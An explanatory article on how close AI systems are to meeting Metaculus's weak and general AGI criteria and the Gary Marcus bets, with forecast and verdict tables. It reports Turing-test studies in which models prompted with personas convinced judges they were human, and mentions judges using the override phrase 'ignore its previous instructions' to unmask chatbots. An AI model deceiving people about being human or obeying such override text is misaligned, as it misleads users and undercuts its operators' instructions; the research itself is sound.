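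- pass, and do so reliably, "a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize"
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande, on which people also score 90 per cent or more
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
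- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play

A single unified system has to perform all four tasks. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays a game. This requirement excludes four specialised programs behind a single chat window. It is explicitly not an additional test of self-knowledge.

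A direct demonstration settles the question, and so does a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers that it could do all four. If people contest a claim, Aguirre and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The resolution date is then the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if they vote much later.

### Turing tests of modern chatbots

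The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the best-known Turing tests of language models. They began with a two-party version, in which a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. They reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4o for a person 77 per cent of the time, but recognised real people only 71 per cent of the time.

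Turing's own game is harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. Jones and Bergen (2026) used this version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with 126 students and 158 online workers. In each round, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Participants spent four rounds judging and four trying to prove they were human. The study produced 1,023 usable games, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

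Some models received only some background information and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could recognize a weak program as a machine. They later repeated the experiment with 396 fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

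| Machine | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

If judges could not tell a machine from a person, it would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won nearly three-quarters, so the judges found it more convincing than the people it played against. It lost most of its games without the persona, and some would count this against it. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind. This is a good reply for the Metaculus criterion, which does not limit how developers may prepare their system.

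The judges' methods are a better reason for doubt. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or used a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the machine to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, judges had identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

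Segersven and Henttonen ran a slower test in Finland in May 2026, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the written language used to train models. They showed the model a description of the game and let it write its own instructions instead of giving it a persona. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges picked the human, 16 picked the machine and three were undecided.

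This result is at chance level, but 36 games are too few to show that judges had no skill. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the figures are compatible with judges being right about 64 per cent of the time and wrong about 28 per cent. The long games also tested the model less thoroughly than their length suggests. The median judge asked only five questions, while answering another judge's questions on the same screen, and the software instructed the model to match the length of the human's answer. Judges who relied on slang and typing errors did worse than chance because they tended to attribute the machine's colloquial Finnish to a person. Judges who probed for known weaknesses of language models did better.

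*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) notes that some people think language models have passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and others deny that they have passed. Only the disagreement about passing matters for Metaculus, because its criterion requires only a pass. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* objected that five minutes is too short and preferred Metaculus's stricter form. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the five minutes come from Turing's forecast, not his test.

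### The Loebner silver medal

The Loebner Prize ran from the early 1990s until 2019 and gave a bronze medal each year to the most human-like program. No program ever won silver, which was for deceiving the judges in a text conversation. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 essay, reconstructs the rules of the 2018 final. Four judges each questioned four pairs of one person and one program, with 25 minutes for each pair. A program that fooled half the judges would have won silver.

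The essay describes this as the hardest of the four Metaculus criteria, because the judges were experts who could adapt their questions to any weakness they found. A chatbot could also reveal itself by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, whose program Mitsuku won bronze in 2018, said that a player who knew the exact population of Norway would not seem very human.

With only four judges, luck also matters a great deal. A perfect imitator would have an even chance of fooling each judge, so it would fool at least two of the four about 69 per cent of the time. If GPT-5 fooled judges as often as it won its fifteen-minute games, it would win silver in about 81 per cent of contests. ELIZA would win it in about 13 per cent. GPT-5 would probably do worse against experts who had 25 minutes for each pair. The criterion requires the system to pass "reliably", so a single contest would not be enough.

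The prize ended before any modern language model could enter. A separate Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, closed to new predictions with a final forecast of 60 per cent and its resolution still pending.

The question on weakly general AI does not depend on the prize itself. It requires a test "of the type" that would win silver, so anyone could still hire four expert judges and follow the 2018 rules. Nobody appears to have done so with a recent model. People dispute whether the criterion has been met. Machines have beaten people in three-party tests of up to fifteen minutes, but the judges were not experts and mostly made conversation.

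### WinoGrande

Etzioni's question about the trophy and the carry-on bag is a Winograd schema, a type of puzzle that researchers once hoped would test common sense more fairly than Turing's game. The original collection had fewer than 300 puzzles. In 2019 researchers at Etzioni's Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000. Each problem is a sentence with a blank and two possible words to fill it. People choose correctly 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

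The larger set was meant to remove an old flaw, which let programs solve some problems by word association. For example, given the invented sentence "The nurse thanked the pilot because the ___ had landed the plane safely", a program could choose "pilot" because the word often appears near "plane", without working out who did what. WinoGrande used an algorithm to discard such problems.

In 2022 Google reported that its ST-MoE model had scored 96.1 per cent on WinoGrande after training on the test's practice problems. General-purpose chatbots came close without such training. OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic reported 88.5 per cent for Claude 3 Opus a year later. Since then the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing WinoGrande scores, because they learn little from the remaining differences between models.

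The algorithm did not remove every flaw. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued that much of the apparent progress on Winograd schemas came from lenient scoring and leftover clues. Scores fell sharply when they gave credit only for solving both versions of a matched pair. In 2025 Ine Gevers and colleagues at the University of Antwerp reworded WinoGrande problems without changing their meaning, and every model they tested did worse. Memorisation explained little of the drop, so the models were probably relying on details of the phrasing.

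The criterion has been met, because its author named WinoGrande as an acceptable test set and ST-MoE scored above 90 per cent on it in 2022. The scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus matter more for the unified-system clause, because ST-MoE was a research model that nobody has shown passing the other three items. A general model of 2026 would very probably exceed 90 per cent, but the last widely cited scores for such models are a point or two below that.

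### SAT mathematics

The 75th percentile in SAT mathematics was a score of 600 out of 800 in 2016. GPT-4 scored 700 in 2023, which OpenAI put at about the 89th percentile. OpenAI gave the model images only for the questions that needed them, whereas Metaculus requires images of whole pages. This difference no longer matters much, because any leading model can now read a photographed exam page, and AI has since outscored the best students on the Putnam, a far harder contest.

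The limit on training data was a bigger obstacle. Language models are trained on a large part of the public internet, where official SAT practice tests have been available for years, so their training data may well include more than ten exams. Companies do not publish complete lists of that data. Under the 2023 wording, a model could have scored 800 and still failed the criterion, or passed it without anyone being able to tell.

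By February 2026 the question no longer included the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Removing it was sensible because nobody could check it, and AI has since met the SAT requirement, which would otherwise have remained in dispute. But the removal also changed the event that people had been forecasting for years. Someone who predicted 2035 because they expected language models to fail the training-data condition was answering a harder question than the one now open.

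### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from the 1980s, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid full of skulls, snakes and locked doors. The game became famous among AI researchers because programs that learned by trial and error could not make progress in it. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program scored zero. The player has to climb down ladders, jump a gap and dodge a skull before reaching the first key, and earns no points on the way. A program that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it has no success to learn from.

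In 2018 OpenAI trained a program that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, and in some runs it found all 24 rooms. The experiments needed about two billion frames of play or more. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is over 9,000 hours, more than 90 times the Metaculus limit.

Language models have read about the game, so they already know that keys open doors and skulls kill, but they are slow. Matuschak, a software designer who called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", thought it was much too slow to play in real time through OpenAI's ordinary service but might manage it on a dedicated machine. He was fairly confident that a specially trained version could already meet the other three criteria.

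In September 2026 Joey Krug, an investor and co-founder of the prediction market Augur, posted a video of GPT-6 Astra playing *Montezuma's Revenge* with pauses for the model's reasoning, but he doubted that the run met the question's detailed criteria.

Astra's pace in another game gives an idea of how much thinking time it uses. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had Astra play through *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in 3,336 actions of its software tools, an average of one every 26 seconds. Most of the puzzles in *Portal* allow that much time between actions, but a skull in *Montezuma's Revenge* keeps moving while the player thinks.

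Whether pauses are allowed depends on the phrase "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". It can mean that the machine must keep up with the game as a person does. It can also mean that only time on the game's own clock counts, so the model may think for as long as it likes between frames. The second reading fits the word "equivalent" better. It also fits the history, since the old programs' problem was that they needed an enormous amount of practice. The criterion also requires the system to "learn" the game. A model that has read a room-by-room guide has arguably done much of its learning before play begins, and the question has never restricted guides to the game, though it once restricted SAT exams.

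The criterion is therefore disputed. A run documented with the number of rooms and hours, and any help the model had, would settle most of the argument. Forecasters did not expect a long wait. In November 2025, the median answer to a separate Metaculus question with a limit of only 30 minutes, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), was 29 April 2026.

### One system for all four

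In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school posted that AI had met several of the criteria for weakly general AI, with only the Atari game left. His claim is defensible if a five-minute Turing test is enough. But the results come from different models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 for the Turing test, ST-MoE for WinoGrande, GPT-4 for the SAT and Astra for the Atari game.

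A trader on the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the unified-system clause. The clause is now less of an obstacle because a single leading model can read images, solve exam problems, play games and explain what it is doing. GPT-6 Astra may well be able to satisfy every criterion with proper preparation, but no public record shows it doing so, and the Turing test would take the most work to arrange. OpenAI could also try to settle the question with a confident statement, but Greg Brockman's remark about an "AGI era" did not mention these criteria.

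### The stricter question

The question about "general" AI opened on 23 August 2020. Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, has a copy titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which resolves by the same criteria and reproduces a later wording of the question. The later wording no longer requires that a typical graduate find the tasks easy, only that at least some people can do them.

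| Feat | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Turing test | Two hours, with text, images and audio files | Open |
| Assembling a model kit | A 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or an equivalent, from instructions written for people | Open |
| Answering questions in many subjects | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average | Disputed |
| Interview-level programming | At least 90% of problems solved with the first answer | Open |

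Somebody must have rewritten at least part of the Metaculus question after people had started forecasting it. The programming problems come from APPS, a collection that did not exist until 2021, and the set of subject questions appeared in September 2020, a few weeks after the Metaculus question opened.

In an adversarial Turing test, the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human and to try to unmask the machine. The two-hour limit is also the length of the interviews in Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor. Pictures and sound give the judge new ways to catch the machine out. A judge could ask for a photograph of a shoe balanced on a book, then for another from the left, and look for inconsistencies between the two. The question requires a system to pass "reliably" but accepts a single demonstration if Metaculus's administrators think the test is well designed.

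Nobody appears to have run such a test. Jones and Bergen limited their games to fifteen minutes and left tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future research. In October 2025, the median forecast on a similar Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was 10 May 2029.

The model car tests whether a robot can follow unfamiliar instructions. In 2018 two robot arms at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore assembled the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but engineers had programmed the order of the steps. A one-eighth-scale Ferrari is over half a metre long and has many more small parts, and the robot would have to work out the steps from the booklet. No robot is publicly known to have built one or anything equivalent, and the simpler task of assembling any LEGO set also remains unsolved. Robots still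 struggle with ordinary housework, so a model kit is likely to be difficult for them, though a single success would be enough to pass the test.

The subject questions come from MMLU, a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues with nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. OpenAI's o1 averaged 92.3 per cent in 2024, above the required average of 90 per cent.

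Errors in the answer key make it harder to judge whether a model meets the requirement of 75 per cent in every subject. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of the questions and found problems in 57 per cent of those on virology, including wrong answers in the key, more than one right answer and unclear wording. If the key is wrong on more than a quarter of a subject's questions, someone who answered every question correctly would score below 75 per cent, while a model could still pass by learning the key's mistakes. No company appears to have published a table with every subject above the threshold. The criterion is disputed because AI has met only half of it, and the other half may depend on these errors.

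APPS contains programming problems at three levels of difficulty, each with automatic tests. The system gets one answer per problem, which must pass every test. When the benchmark appeared, the best model in the original comparison solved under 1 per cent of the interview-level problems. Programming is now among AI's strongest skills. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, which are much harder than interview questions.

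Even so, no score of 90 per cent on the interview-level problems seems to be public, because researchers moved on to harder benchmarks before models reached it. The tests in APPS also have faults. DeepMind researchers checked a sample of solutions that had passed them and found that 60 per cent were wrong. Tests that accept wrong solutions raise a model's score, but a test that expects the wrong output would lower it by failing a correct program. The criterion is still open, probably only because no one has run the test.

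The stricter question resolves on whichever of these comes first: a demonstration of all four feats, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two chosen experts. A developer could therefore settle it without demonstrating feats such as building a model car, if its statement was confident and people believed it.

### How the forecasts moved

Forecasts on both questions have moved towards earlier dates over the long run. In early 2022 forecasters expected weakly general AI in roughly 2042, but by that summer, after several striking new models, they expected it in about 2028. For general AI, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 that the average forecast had dropped in four years from 50 years away to five.

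Since then the forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. The table combines figures from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) with those for October 2025 and October 2026. The last column gives the range that forecasters thought had a 50% chance of containing the date.

| Question and time | Median | Even chance of falling between |
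|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, with 1,663 forecasters | 2 May 2027 | 28 December 2025 and 9 May 2030 |
| Weakly general AI, late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – |
| Weakly general AI, 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 |
| General AI, with 1,499 forecasters | 4 April 2030 | 10 October 2026 and 18 April 2038 |
| General AI, late October 2025 | June 2033 | 13 October 2028 and June 2045 |
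| General AI, 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 and October 2036 |

The forecast for weakly general AI has already been too early once. The Metaculus median was 18 October 2025 when the market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 opened. That day passed without a resolution, and by the end of the month the median was almost exactly two years after that date. It then hardly moved for a year, although AI progressed enormously. Forecasters who thought the remaining obstacles were technical should have moved to a much earlier date. The forecasters may instead have been predicting when somebody would hold a proper Turing test, or how the three judges would vote.

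In October 2026 forecasters also gave about a one-in-four chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of these predictions were probably out of date, but such predictions can also be reasonable, because the question resolves to the day a qualifying system first became public. If Aguirre and two experts decided next year that GPT-6 Astra had met the criteria in September 2026, the official arrival date of weakly general AI would be earlier than most forecasters had predicted.

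The forecasts also imply that superintelligent AI will arrive before general AI. On a related question, the median forecaster expected the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, this gives January 2030, about ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from different questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, against 1,900 for general AI. Still, the order makes sense if forecasters took the criteria literally, because an AI could surpass people at every kind of mental work before anyone had given a robot the model Ferrari to build, as the criteria for general AI require.

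## The tests and bets of Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis

Metaculus built its criteria largely from exams, games and benchmarks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of current AI, preferred tasks with no ready-made benchmark, such as following a film or cooking in a stranger's kitchen. In 2022 he compiled five such tasks with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and his co-author on the book *Rebooting AI*, and offered Elon Musk a bet on them. In 2024 Marcus made a bet on a longer list with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. That bet runs until the end of 2027.

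### The comprehension challenge

In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, fooled a third of the judges in a Turing test contest. Marcus's Scientific American article *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* prints part of the chatbot's conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. When Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, the program suggested three and changed the subject to Aaronson's job. In an interview broadcast by WKNO FM (2014), Marcus called the contest "kind of a gullibility test".

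Marcus proposed replacing the Turing test with a "comprehension challenge" in a *New Yorker* blog post. A program would have to "watch any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video and answer questions about its content". One of his sample questions was why Walter White, the chemistry teacher turned drug maker in *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed. A program can't dodge such a question with a joke, and a viewer has to work out the answer from what the characters want and fear.

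In January 2015 Marcus and two colleagues gathered about 50 researchers in Austin, Texas, to plan a successor to the Turing test. They settled on a competition with several events because they thought no single test could measure intelligence, just as no single event measures athletic ability. The comprehension challenge was a natural candidate for one of the events, but someone still had to write its questions.

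Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, proposed collecting comprehension questions through a game for three people. The reader and the judge know a story, such as a newly published spy thriller, but the guesser does not. In each round, the reader or the guesser asks a question and both answer it. The judge then tries to tell from the unsigned answers which one is the reader. The question and answers go on a shared whiteboard, from which the guesser gradually learns the plot.

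Early in the game, asking who leaked the secrets would expose the guesser at once. The game ends when no new question helps the judge do better than chance. By then the whiteboard should hold everything that separates someone who has read the thriller from someone who hasn't, and the organisers can combine the results of many games into an exam for machines. A shrewd guesser could end a game early and leave few questions, so it is worth playing many times.

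The challenge remains open, mainly because nobody has built the full exam. After GPT-4.5 succeeded in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, Marcus estimated in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the exam would cost $25 million to $50 million. People would have to keep writing new questions, because analyses of a popular programme appear online within hours, and they might have to mark the answers by hand. Marcus was willing to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance.

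### The offer to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, replied the next day with an open letter. He and Davis had just written some criteria at the request of someone working with Metaculus, and he adapted them into five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

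- "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on", including who the characters are and what motivates them
- "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations" and so on, including what the book implies but doesn't state
- "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen", an extension of Wozniak's coffee test
- "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language, or by working with a non-expert user, without gluing together existing libraries
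- "take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and turn them into a symbolic form that software can verify

Musk, or anyone else who took the bet, would win if AI could do at least three of the five. Marcus argued that one or two would not justify the word "general". In June 2024 he added that a single system had to do all three. He called this a clarification, but it made the bet harder to win, since the original wording mentioned only "AI". Nobody had accepted the bet by then, so the change did not affect anyone.

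The first stake was $100,000. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other experts raised the total to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on a website alongside Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor. Ben Goertzel thought passing the tests would signify real progress. Musk did not answer, so the wager never took effect, though anyone can still judge whether an AI system passes the tests.

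In the letter, Marcus also explained why the words "reliably" and "arbitrary" matter. He argued that AI learns common situations from plentiful data and fails in rare ones, where data is scarce. In one such failure a few weeks earlier, a Tesla that its owner had summoned by remote control hit a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Tests limited to ordinary kitchens and well-known proofs would miss this weakness, which he thought would keep AGI from arriving by 2029.

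### Films and novels

Length is no longer much of an obstacle. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, and several leading models accept a million. Google's Gemini models can also process a feature film, usually by sampling one frame a second, or about 7,200 of the 173,000 frames in a two-hour film. That is enough to follow most plots, but a model could miss a quick glance that reveals who is lying.

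In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 84.8 per cent on VideoMME, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos of up to an hour. *Movie Facts and Fibs*, by Emmanouil Zaranis and colleagues, came closer to Marcus's item that year. It used more than 50 full-length films and paired true claims about motives, causes and the order of events with plausible but false ones. A model had to judge both claims in a pair correctly. Models did much worse than people. Newer models are surely better, but no equally careful test of them on whole films seems to be public.

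In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues had used the same method on recent novels. GPT-4o judged both claims correctly in 55.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and did better when the answer lay in one sentence than when it depended on the whole book. Scores then rose quickly, and in April 2025 OpenAI's o3 answered every question correctly on stories of about 96,000 words in Fiction.LiveBench, another test of long-story comprehension. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, concluded at the end of that year that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task.

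The novel item is the closest of the five to being met, but whether it has been met is disputed and depends on what "reliably" means. A model that answers 98 per cent of questions correctly would make at least one mistake on about 64 per cent of novels if asked 50 questions about each. Most people would probably make a mistake too, so a judge who used human readers as the standard might pass the model, while one who expected no errors would fail it.

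The film item is also disputed. It doesn't include the word "reliably", and "a movie" could mean a single film, so one accurate account would be enough if the item is read literally. That would be much easier than the 2014 test, which covered "any arbitrary" programme.

### Bug-free code

AI agents now write programs far longer than 10,000 lines. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. The compiler had about 100,000 lines, and writing it took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access and used only the standard library of the language they were writing in, so they were not combining existing compilers. Their compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

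The compiler had bugs. It passed about 99 per cent of the tests in most of the standard compiler test suites, and Carlini reported that new features and repairs often broke things that had worked. Marcus's item also requires a plain description or a non-expert user, but Carlini is an expert and designed the tests that guided the agents.

A games forecast from 2026 is closer to that part of the item. According to *hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence's review of its own predictions, several visual novels on sale were advertised as made almost entirely by AI. The author suspected that people had given most of them much more guidance than a one-paragraph prompt. A harder version of the forecast required an original text game with at least ten hours of play that was as good as a celebrated game made by people. Two AI models that helped with the scoring agreed that this had clearly not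 happened yet.

"Bug-free" can mean at least three things:

| Meaning | How to check it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The program passes a fixed set of tests | Run the tests | Any situation that the tests leave out |
| Users find no faults over a long period | Wait and collect reports | Faults that nobody has triggered yet |
| A computer-checked proof shows that the program matches its specification | Run the proof checker | Mistakes in the specification itself |

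The last is the strictest, but it doesn't suit a non-expert's description. Suppose the secretary of a village hall asks for a booking program and forgets to mention cancellations. If the program keeps the deposit on a cancelled booking, the secretary may call that a bug, although nothing in the description forbids it. A good programmer would have asked about cancellations, so the item partly tests whether the machine can find out what somebody wants, as Etzioni's AI doctor would have to do with patients.

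The code item remains open. No public result shows a system consistently producing programs of this size in which independent testers find no faults. If a judge accepted a fixed set of tests instead, today's best agents could well pass on programs easier to write than a compiler.

### Machine-checked proofs

A published proof skips many steps because other mathematicians can fill them in. To formalise it, somebody rewrites it in a language such as Lean, whose software checks every step. The software confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement means the same as the one in the paper.

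Progress here has been rapid. In September 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. reported that its AI agent Gauss had taken three weeks to formalise the strong prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich had set the task in January 2024, and human volunteers had made only partial progress. In early 2026 Gauss completed formal versions of proofs by Maryna Viazovska and others about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Mathematicians had prepared detailed outlines for some of this work.

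In the autumn, GPT-6 Astra formalised OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a result at the frontier of mathematics. Astra had not found the proof, but Marcus's item requires only that an AI translate a proof into symbolic form.

The item is still disputed because of the word "arbitrary". Somebody chose the proof in each of these cases. A proof drawn at random from a journal might take ten pages and depend on a theory that no library of formal mathematics contains, so a system would have to formalise that theory first. The proof might also be wrong, in which case no system could formalise it as it stands.

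### The score on Marcus's five items

The cooking item remains open, since no robot is publicly known to have passed even the coffee test in an unfamiliar home. The result for all five items depends on how strictly a judge interprets a few words.

| Item | Deciding word | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | "accurately" | Pass | Fail | Disputed |
| Novel | "reliably" | Pass | Fail | Disputed |
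| Cooking | "arbitrary" | Fail | Fail | Open |
| Code | "bug-free" | Fail | Fail | Open |
| Proofs | "arbitrary" | Pass | Fail | Disputed |

AI has already passed three of the five tests by a lenient standard, but none by a strict one. Three passes would be enough for Musk to have won if one system could do all three. With three years left before the deadline, his side of the bet looks much more likely to win. Forecasters thought so by January 2025, when they gave a 96 per cent chance on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* that more than two of the five would happen before 2030. They gave 99 per cent for the novel item and 90 per cent for the proofs.

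### The bet with Miles Brundage

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 expecting rapid progress. On 30 December he and Marcus announced a bet, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, on ten tasks from two of Marcus's earlier lists. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, and would then choose a charity to receive $2,000 from Marcus. Otherwise, Marcus chooses a charity to receive $20,000 from Brundage. Each has promised to donate his own sum whatever happens, so the bet only decides who chooses the charity.

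At these odds, Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17 per cent chance in January 2025, though only 54 people had answered. According to a note on the bet, the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and do not mean that Marcus lacks confidence.

The bettors will agree on a panel of judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges will determine whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline with modest resources, which the bettors suggest should mean about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task therefore doesn't fail just because no company tried it. Ten separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, as a person would study screenwriting before attempting a screenplay.

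The mathematics task changed after Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, discussed his concerns about it with Davis, who had framed the original. The softened version uses only proofs that rely on existing formal libraries, or that a reader could trace back to them through a limited number of extra pages. The AI would have to formalise 20 papers with such proofs, from different areas of mathematics, and get all 20 right.

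This removes the worst problem with the word "arbitrary", but requiring 20 out of 20 is still strict. A system that succeeds with 95 per cent of papers would pass only about 36 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds with 99 per cent would pass about 82 per cent of the time. The terms also left the number of extra pages to be announced.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
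| Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Models accept whole films, but did worse than people in 2025 | Disputed |
| Reliably answer questions on new mainstream novels, beyond the literal text | Very high scores on long stories | Disputed |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious hallucinations | Fluent drafts, but no known blind comparison with the newspaper's | Disputed |
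| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Excellent results on unfamiliar puzzle games | Disputed |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Strong drafts, but courts still find invented cases | Disputed |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code, as in the 2022 item | Much longer programs, with bugs | Open |
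| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with little or no human help | No such book known | Open |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No such screenplay known | Open |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Major results in mathematics | Disputed |
| Formalise published proofs, under the softened rules | Many successes, but no known trial on 20 papers | Disputed |

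On video games, AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. This comes very close to meeting the bet's requirement for puzzle games. It is weaker evidence for "almost any" game, because fast action games don't give the player time to stop and think.

The record of court sanctions makes the legal task look harder than it is. Software can look up every citation before a brief is filed, so invented cases are largely avoidable, and many of the lawyers whom judges have caught citing them didn't check. The panel decides whether a brief is persuasive.

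The outcome of the discovery task depends on whether mathematics counts as science. The Navier–Stokes proof would impress a prize committee, but it is one theorem about equations, and a strict judge could ask for a discovery about the physical world that changes how scientists think. A commenter on the bet suggested that a specialised system such as AlphaFold, whose protein predictions had just earned its developers a Nobel Prize, might succeed. But AlphaFold relied on a large human team, which the condition about human involvement rules out.

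If the judges gave Brundage every disputed task, he would have seven, one short of victory. The code task looks like his best chance of an eighth. He also has another year, and the judges need only find that a task is feasible. But if they reject the books and the screenplays, he would need to win all eight of the others.

### What Marcus and Brundage have said since

In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none had been reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions* judged him correct. The same review quotes Brundage as expecting, "very roughly", something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. Brundage does not appear to have commented publicly on how the bet stood in 2026.

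In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day the model's puzzle-game results came out, Marcus (2026) called Astra impressive but did not accept that it was AGI. The ARC Prize organisers had found that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes on how each game worked. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, and he found the result "extraordinarily vindicating". He thought the key question was how robust the ability was, and expected problems in open-ended real-world tasks. According to AGI Society, Marcus cited the ten tasks in reply when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived.

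His expectation matches the table fairly well. AI has done best where a computer can check the answer, as with proofs and puzzle games, and the book and screenplay tasks are furthest from being met. Code is harder to classify, since tests can check much of it but can't show that no bugs remain.

### Whether the cooking item tests robotics

A machine could fail the cooking item because it lacks good hands rather than intelligence. The same objection applies to the manual jobs in Nilsson's employment test.

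Marcus replied that a household robot needs much more than good hands. He told The Next Web (*Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022) that it must also understand what people want and plan how to do it safely and efficiently. In his letter to Musk, he added that every home is different and has its own dangers. A cook who finds no butter has to think of a substitute, and one who hears that a guest is allergic to nuts has to check the labels.

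This shows that cooking requires intelligence, but not that a robot that fails at it lacks intelligence. One way to check whether the robot's body is the problem would be to have the AI watch through a headset camera and direct a willing person who doesn't know how to cook. If the dinner turned out well, the robot's failures would more likely be due to its body.

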